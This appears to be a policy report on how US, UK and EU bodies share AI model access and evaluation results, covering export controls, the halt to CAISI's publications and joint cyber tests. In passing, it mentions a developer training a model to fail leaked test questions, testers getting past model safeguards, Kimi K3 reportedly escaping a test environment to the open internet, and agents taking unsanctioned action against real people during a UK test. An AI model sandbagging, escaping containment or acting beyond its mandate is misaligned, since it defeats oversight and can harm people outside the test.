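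Test questions belong to whoever wrote them, which may be a government laboratory, a university or a private company. US law restricts the sharing of questions that contain classified information, such as details of nuclear weapons, and a leak could help somebody build one. Even harmless questions become less useful if they leak, because developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model can answer 30 per cent of 200 questions. If it then memorises the answers to 50 of them from its training data and still answers 30 per cent of the other 150, it scores 95 out of 200, or 47.5 per cent. A developer that wanted to hide a dangerous capability could instead train the model to fail the leaked questions.

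The evaluator has the results of a test, and the developer usually does too. An overall score gives an attacker little help, but a full transcript may contain working attack code or a way around the model's safeguards. Competitors could also learn from an unreleased model's results what the developer is about to sell. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. The institute's unpublished agreements with developers may restrict sharing further.

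Access to a closed-weight model normally comes from its developer, so a European authority needs either the developer's consent or a formal demand under the AI Act. US export rules may add another condition. Theft could do more harm if the authority holds a copy of the weights than if it has only remote access, because the developer can cut off a stolen account but cannot recall stolen weights.

### Article 78 and information held in Brussels

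Article 78 of the AI Act, on confidentiality, requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and classified information. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it.

The article does allow the Commission to share confidential information with a foreign regulatory authority where necessary, provided that the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. It is unclear whether the US institute qualifies, because it does not regulate anybody. The Commission might interpret "regulatory authorities" broadly enough to include it, but a developer whose secrets were shared could then argue that the Commission had no right to pass them on.

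It is unclear whether the EU and the United States have a confidentiality arrangement that covers AI evaluations. The Leuven commitment of 2024 did not include one. Since 2007, an agreement between the two sides has governed how each must protect classified information it receives from the other. That agreement would apply if the United States shared results from the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. But it does not oblige either side to share anything or cover business secrets that neither side has classified.

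### The talks over Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber

When Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, it limited access to about 40 partner organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, through Project Glasswing. The partners were to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The British AI Security Institute could also test it, but no EU authority could.

In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer and said that talks with Anthropic had not yet reached that stage after four or five meetings. He did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission had not decided who would receive OpenAI's model. Regnier named the AI Office, the Commission's digital department and ENISA,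 the EU's cybersecurity agency, as possible recipients, but gave no details of how they would keep it secure.

Commission officials then travelled to San Francisco in late May to ask Anthropic for access. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Give EU's Cybersecurity Agency Access To Mythos*, a Bloomberg report, says Anthropic agreed within days to let ENISA join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to settle the terms. According to diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*, one open question was what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model. An agency that uses a remote model to look for flaws in its own software may have to send that software to the company's servers.

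ENISA did not get the model until September. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), Regnier confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5 but would not have access to the newer Mythos 5.1. A person familiar with the matter said the British institute had not received Mythos 5.1 either.

BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported the next day that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether OpenAI handed over GPT-5.5 Cyber, the model it had offered in May.

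These arrangements did not necessarily give the AI Office anything to test. ENISA helps EU institutions and member states defend against cyberattacks but does not enforce the AI Act. ENISA's tests can show European defenders what kinds of flaws a model finds, but the AI Office also has to consider biological weapons and loss of human control. The Commission had to negotiate for access in the spring because its power to demand it took effect only in August.

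### The export order of June 2026

Before ENISA and Anthropic could agree on terms, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on Friday 12 June placing export controls on Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards for public use. The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it, Axios reported. They also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably separate users by nationality, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*, so it shut down both models for everyone.

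An administration official told Axios that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the company as Amazon.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any such technique. It also said that the US government, the British institute and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before its launch, but it did not name any EU authority among them.

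#### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which under US export law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

The legal basis for applying one to an AI model was weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered foreigners from every country. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

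US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The essay argues that a model's answers to a user's questions probably don't count as a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Distillation seems a weak reason for the government to treat every conversation with a model as an export. A foreign company can use this technique to copy a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners do not cover the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

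If conversations with an American model count as exports, a European agency may need a US licence even to test the model remotely. If they don't, the agency would probably need a licence only to receive a copy of a controlled model's weights, since handing over weights more clearly releases the technology. Legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers could also count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop other controlled items. Under that theory, an American evaluator might need a licence to send Brussels a transcript containing certain attack code.

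A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, and it is unclear whether a court will still decide the question.

#### How long the restrictions lasted

The department first eased the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved US organisations and their foreign employees, according to a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would restore access from the next day, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

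Foreign users therefore lost Fable for almost three weeks. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports two weeks, which is closer to the time before the restrictions were first eased. The uncertainty lasted longer for Mythos. Bloomberg reported in September that foreign institutions' access had remained unresolved even after Washington relaxed the rules.

Lutnick said that in return for the US lifting the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models and report any malicious activity to the US government. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that the company also promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models. Washington may therefore influence who gets a new Anthropic model without another export order.

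In the same month, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners at the White House's request. A European authority left off such a list would have no formal order to challenge.

#### The effect on European authorities

The order harmed European authorities' plans more than their current work. ENISA had an offer from Anthropic but was not yet using the model, and Bloomberg reported that the restrictions complicated the agency's negotiations. Ordinary European customers, however, lost a product they were already using.

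The Commission said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called for cooperation on powerful models and said that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). António Costa, the president of the European Council, later put AI sovereignty and international cooperation on the agenda for a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November.

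European researchers disagreed about how to prevent another cut-off. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe must develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. European models could help banks and hospitals defend themselves if Washington cut them off again, but they would not help the AI Office check the American models that Europeans use. Röttger's approach therefore seems more useful for supervision.

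The two legal systems could also conflict. If the Commission ordered a developer to provide a model for evaluation while a US order like the one in June 2026 was in force, the developer would need an American licence to comply. Without one, it would have to break either European or American law. The problem did not arise in June because the Commission could not yet demand access.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

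In the same month, the White House cut off a source of test results that European officials could use without any agreement. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI could continue its tests and share the results inside the government.

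The announcement of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the web in May. The Journal's sources also said that White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished the executive order.

The administration has not explained the halt in detail. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links it to fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a report explaining how a model found a serious flaw could help attackers before anyone repairs it. Thurnherr adds that leaked results can point hostile groups towards research they would not otherwise have considered promising.

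This argument is a better reason to leave details out of a report than to publish nothing. It is especially weak for Chinese models with public weights, since attackers can download and test those themselves. According to the Journal, some officials suspected a struggle for control in which Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving CAISI's role.

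#### Objections from Congress

Members of both parties objected, mainly because they wanted the public to know about weaknesses in Chinese models. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June. In his letter, published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Senator Ted Budd's office, 2026), he asked them to allow publication "to the extent possible". He said CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, and that open findings help other researchers.

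Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Lutnick in August to justify the halt. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, he pointed out that the administration had instructed CAISI, in its own AI Action Plan, to study Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and to publish its findings as appropriate. He wrote that CAISI had reportedly left this subject out of its latest evaluations, and asked for answers by 1 September.

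#### Publication since June

At least one assessment has appeared since the halt. In July, NIST published a preliminary report by CAISI and the British institute on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two bodies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software. Because the model was Chinese, the report carried little risk of exposing an American developer's secrets.

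This exception does not seem to have restored regular publication. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the institute, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. The government has also released little about its new testing framework under the executive order. In September it gave the campaign group Protect Democracy 132 pages of records in response to a freedom-of-information request and lawsuit. Marcus (2026) says in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these records reveal the framework only "very partly".

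The AI Office loses the most with closed American models, because it has to rely on what the developer reports unless it obtains access itself. It can download a Chinese model with public weights and run its own tests.

### How the 2025 proposal compares with events

Before these restrictions, Thurnherr proposed a simple way to decide what the American and British institutes should share with the Network. An official would first ask whether sharing something would help build trust, skills or agreement, and then whether it contained company secrets or whether a leak would advance dangerous capabilities or harm national security. If it was useful and carried neither risk, the institute should share it. Clear risks would be a reason to withhold it, and if the risks were uncertain, the institute would decide case by case.

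| Thurnherr's advice | Examples | Events since |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | CAISI published draft guidance, and the Network completed its own |
| Decide case by case | Detailed methods, results for released models, forecasts | The White House halted CAISI's reports, though one on Kimi K3 later appeared |
| Withhold from the Network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Results and access before release, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Washington cut off foreign access to two models, and ENISA later gained access to one of them |

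The advice to share by default has worked well. Network members agreed on written guidance in July 2026, a month after the US government restricted models and results.

The proposal is less helpful on access, because Thurnherr expected the institutes to have a strong influence over what reached the Network. In 2026 Anthropic negotiated directly with the Commission, and Transformer found that CAISI had little influence on the export controls, so an institute could have followed Thurnherr's advice fully and still had no say in whether ENISA got access to Mythos.

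Thurnherr also separates results shared before deployment from those shared afterwards. Mythos fits neither group easily, because Anthropic released it only to selected partners. A European bank included in such a release might know more about the model than the AI Office did, even though the model was already in use.

Incident reports raise a similar difficulty. Thurnherr recommends caution with detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, because they could reveal weaknesses that thieves might use to steal a model. In the summer of 2026, however, the main concern was models that broke into other organisations' systems. The victims and their governments needed information quickly, which was also why France's G7 proposal included incidents. An institute could share the attack method and the list of affected systems while withholding details of the developer's own security.

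### When findings could reach a regulator

The proposal treats the Network largely as a single recipient, but the AI Office differs from the other members because the Commission can fine the companies whose models the members test. A developer might give the US institute a version of its model without safeguards, expecting only technical advice in return. If the institute sent its findings to Brussels, they could help the Commission build a case against the developer. Article 78 would require the AI Office to keep the findings confidential, but would not stop it from using them to enforce the Act.

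#### The case for keeping the findings separate

The US institute depends on developers cooperating voluntarily. Thurnherr warns that if an institute shares information too widely, companies that are not legally obliged to cooperate may stop sharing information with it. They could hold back early versions of a model or disclose fewer of its faults. Both the institute and those it hoped to warn would then know less about the danger.

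Keeping the findings in Washington also protects the limits that European law places on the Commission's requests to companies. The Commission should not be able to avoid those limits by asking an American agency for the same material. A test result can also mislead a regulator who does not know whether the model's safeguards were on.

Politics is also an obstacle, because staff with orders to resist foreign regulation could hardly volunteer evidence for a European case against an American company.

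#### The case for sharing the findings

The strength of the argument about candour depends on what the company could otherwise keep from the AI Office. The Commission can already demand documents and access from the company. If the Commission would eventually obtain the same result, withholding that result mainly delays the regulator and makes somebody repeat an expensive test. A company that has described its models honestly to both governments also has less to fear from an exchange.

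Sharing could also alert the AI Office to dangers it would not know to ask about. The Commission has already had to learn of some incidents from the press, and officials can make little use of formal requests until they suspect that something has happened. If the US institute found that a model on sale in Europe could disable hospital networks, the harm from waiting to share this could easily outweigh the company's wish for confidentiality.

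#### Sharing with the company's consent

The developer can pass on the US institute's findings itself. Under the Code of Practice, signatories already tell the AI Office about the work of external evaluators, and a developer could include the institute's report in its own submission. This would avoid the Article 78 problem and keep the American agency out of European enforcement. But a developer might leave out an unfavourable result unless the Code required disclosure, and it could not pass on a classified report without US permission.

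Competition authorities have a more formal solution, the waiver. When American and European officials review the same merger, they often ask the companies for written permission to discuss their confidential information with each other. A developer could sign a similar waiver for one model or one set of results, but it would have less reason to do so. Merging companies want both authorities to approve the deal quickly, whereas a developer does not need the US institute's approval to release a model.

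## What closer cooperation looks like in the US–UK partnership

The US institute's closest partner is the UK AI Security Institute, which was called the UK AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The two have tested unreleased models together and published joint results, which the US institute and the AI Office have never done. Even so, in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them.

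### The agreement of April 2024

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to Science|Business (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes agreed to build a common approach to testing, look into staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Computer Weekly's *US and UK agree AI safety collaboration* reports that they also planned to share basic safety research and information about the capabilities and risks of AI models.

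The American and British institutes promised to test a public model, and they arguably kept that promise in the Network's pilot of autumn 2024. The Leuven commitment, which the United States and the EU made later in the same week as that promise, included no such test.

### Joint tests of unreleased models

By then the two institutes had already gone further, publishing their first joint pre-deployment evaluation in November 2024. They had tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October, examining its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and trying to get around its safeguards.

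Each institute ran its own tests and compared the updated model with earlier ones. On most tests of ability, it roughly matched the best earlier models or did somewhat better. Testers got past its safeguards in most cases.

In the Network's pilot, by contrast, the teams ran the same benchmarks. Two small institutes can check more by running different tests, and a weakness that both find is probably real. But if their scores differ, it is hard to tell whether the model or the tests caused the difference. The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together the following month.

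The work continued after the change of administration in Washington. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the British institute had tested the product's safeguards against biological misuse. The two seem to have worked in parallel, each on the subject it knew best.

### The evaluation of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They published their first findings on 23 July, a week after the model's release, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice expects evaluators to have at least 20 business days for most full evaluations, but the institutes could work faster because they ran only a few tests and had other models' results to compare with.

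One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, which until then was the strongest at hacking among models with public weights.

The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20. Kimi K3 could still have some ability to do it. If the tasks were a random sample of such flaws, a model that succeeded 7 per cent of the time would fail all 41 about one time in 20.

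The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not stated |
| Strongest US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model can complete the attack. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. The average step reached is more informative because it also counts partial progress.

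NIST concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and its designers had made sure there was a route through it.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks, but the institutes were not testing whether it would leave a test environment without being told to. In August it reportedly did so during another organisation's test and reached the open internet, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats.

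The AI Office could have tested Kimi K3 itself but would have had more trouble comparing it with the closed American models. The institutes tested those models with some safeguards switched off, and only the developers can provide such versions. In July the Commission could not yet demand them.

NIST does not say which institute ran which test, so it is hard to judge how closely the two teams worked.

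### The White House's request of September 2026

*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to obtain a model and depends on the goodwill of developers. It also depends on the US government, as events in September showed. Citing Politico, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

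The institute had not received Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of US organisations. But it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and its director, Henry de Zoete, cited this in a letter to a parliamentary committee as evidence that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he said a recent summit with King Charles III had made the breakthrough possible. By then the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It is unclear whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1.

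When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution seems justified, since the institutes' 2024 memorandum did not prevent the request and British ministers had to lobby for a solution. The AI Office is in a weaker political position in Washington, so it could expect more difficulty in the same situation.

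### What made the partnership possible

Four conditions help explain how the two institutes came to test unreleased models together. The AI Office meets some of them.

| Condition | US and British institutes | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' consent | Both have voluntary agreements with developers | Holds informal talks with developers; can demand access to models on the EU market |
| Security clearances and secure channels | Both governments belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership | Has the 2007 EU–US agreement on classified information; unclear how many staff have clearance |
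| Shared tools | Both publish testing software and have run tests together | Has used American and British software in a Network exercise |
| No power to fine | Neither can fine a developer | The Commission can fine providers |

Shared tools are the easiest condition to meet, because much of the software is free. For instance, UK AISI has released optstop, a program that the AI Office could use without asking permission. It repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough.

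Secure channels are harder to set up. The US and UK have exchanged intelligence for decades as members of the Five Eyes, along with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The AI Office would have to show that its staff and computers could protect a transcript containing, say, attack code or details of a pathogen.

The Commission's power to fine developers is probably the biggest obstacle, because a developer would have to consider whether a joint test with the AI Office could lead to a case against it. The Commission cannot remove this worry by promising to be lenient, since it has a duty to enforce the Act.

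The US institute also has practical reasons to work with the UK institute. The UK institute has a much larger budget, so a joint test gives the US institute access to staff and computing that it could not afford itself. The US institute would gain less from a joint test with the EU AI Office, because the Office has less experience testing unreleased models.

### The four levels of engagement

Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief from Oxford, offer a way to compare these relationships. They wrote it about the British institute and the AI Office but suggest that other pairs of institutions could use it too. They distinguish four levels:

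- **Collaboration:** teams from both institutions work together on a common problem.
- **Coordination:** each institution adapts its work to the other's, so that their results are compatible and they avoid duplication.
- **Communication:** they share information without expecting each other to act differently.
- **Separation:** they work independently because the subject is sensitive, their priorities differ or joint work would cost too much.

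The levels apply to activities, so two institutions can collaborate on one task and keep another separate. The US and UK institutes have reached collaboration on testing, where they have evaluated the same models and published common findings, including on models the public could not yet use. The White House's request in September pushed part of the relationship towards separation, at least for the newest models.

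The US–EU relationship consists mostly of communication. Thurnherr and colleagues noted in March 2025 that the AI Office had dealt with the US institute mainly through "technical dialogues" and the first meeting of the Network. The two bodies have since coordinated to a limited extent through the Network's voluntary guidance. They still handle results and access for individual models separately.

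The US–UK tests do not fit the brief's advice very well. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend collaborating on subjects that are not very sensitive and keeping other work separate, such as pre-deployment evaluations of national security threats. Every additional recipient of such information could leak it. Yet the American and British institutes chose to collaborate on this kind of evaluation. Whether the partners trust each other to protect a test seems to matter more than how sensitive it is, and the brief's scale does not measure trust directly.

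### The British institute as a go-between

The British institute has run joint tests with the US institute, and with the AI Office in the Network's cybersecurity exercise. It also coordinates the Network. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has presented his country as an "honest broker" on AI.

Thurnherr and colleagues propose a memorandum between the British institute and the AI Office as a starting point for making their test results compatible. The British institute would focus on new test methods, the most advanced capabilities and free testing software. The AI Office would work on standard procedures, their use in regulation and support for outside evaluators. This division would suit the AI Office because it could use British tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

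The brief also suggests that the two bodies jointly fund researchers who would move between their offices, and that they evaluate models together after release. As of March 2025, the AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations, while the British institute had evaluated 16 models. The AI Office has since hired more technical staff and taken part in the Network's exercise, so joint tests are now more realistic.

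The brief recommends that the two sides communicate about incidents and have a guide to terms, because they may define an incident differently. This is more necessary now that UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its cybersecurity tests. If such an incident affected people in the EU, the AI Office would want to know quickly, even if UK AISI could not share everything about the model.

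A go-between could pass on test methods, software and general findings about what advanced models can do. It would be much less free to share an unreleased American model or its test results, because developers might stop providing them and the US government could object. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, announced plans in April 2026 to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and said this should not be seen as weakening the relationship with the United States.

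### What London and Brussels have signed

The British institute and the AI Office do not seem to have signed an agreement with each other by early December 2026, although the British government made three other agreements on AI testing that year:

- **Australia, May:** The two countries' institutes signed a memorandum on sharing research and information about advanced models. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says it also allows for staff exchanges.
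- **Canada, October:** The two governments renewed a partnership from 2024 and agreed to explore coordinated evaluations. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) reports that they will use Five Eyes channels for some sensitive information.
- **Norway, November:** Ministers said they would strengthen cooperation between the British institute and AI Norway by sharing good practice in testing and knowledge of advanced models, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

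Norway's statement may be the most useful precedent for the AI Office, because Norway is outside Five Eyes. The statement covers methods and general knowledge, and includes no promise of joint tests of unreleased models.

The EU and the United Kingdom came closest to an agreement at their summit in Brussels on 20 November, where they decided to launch a Digital Partnership. It "could cover" AI security and safety, according to *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* by techUK, a British industry association. That wording leaves them free to omit model testing. They intend to begin early in 2027 but have not yet settled how the partnership will work, according to ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*.

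Ten days later, Burnham made a broader offer, saying he was opening up the British institute's expertise to other countries. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The AI Office could accept help with methods under this offer without waiting for the Digital Partnership. It would still need the developer's agreement, and probably Washington's, to test an unreleased American model alongside the British.
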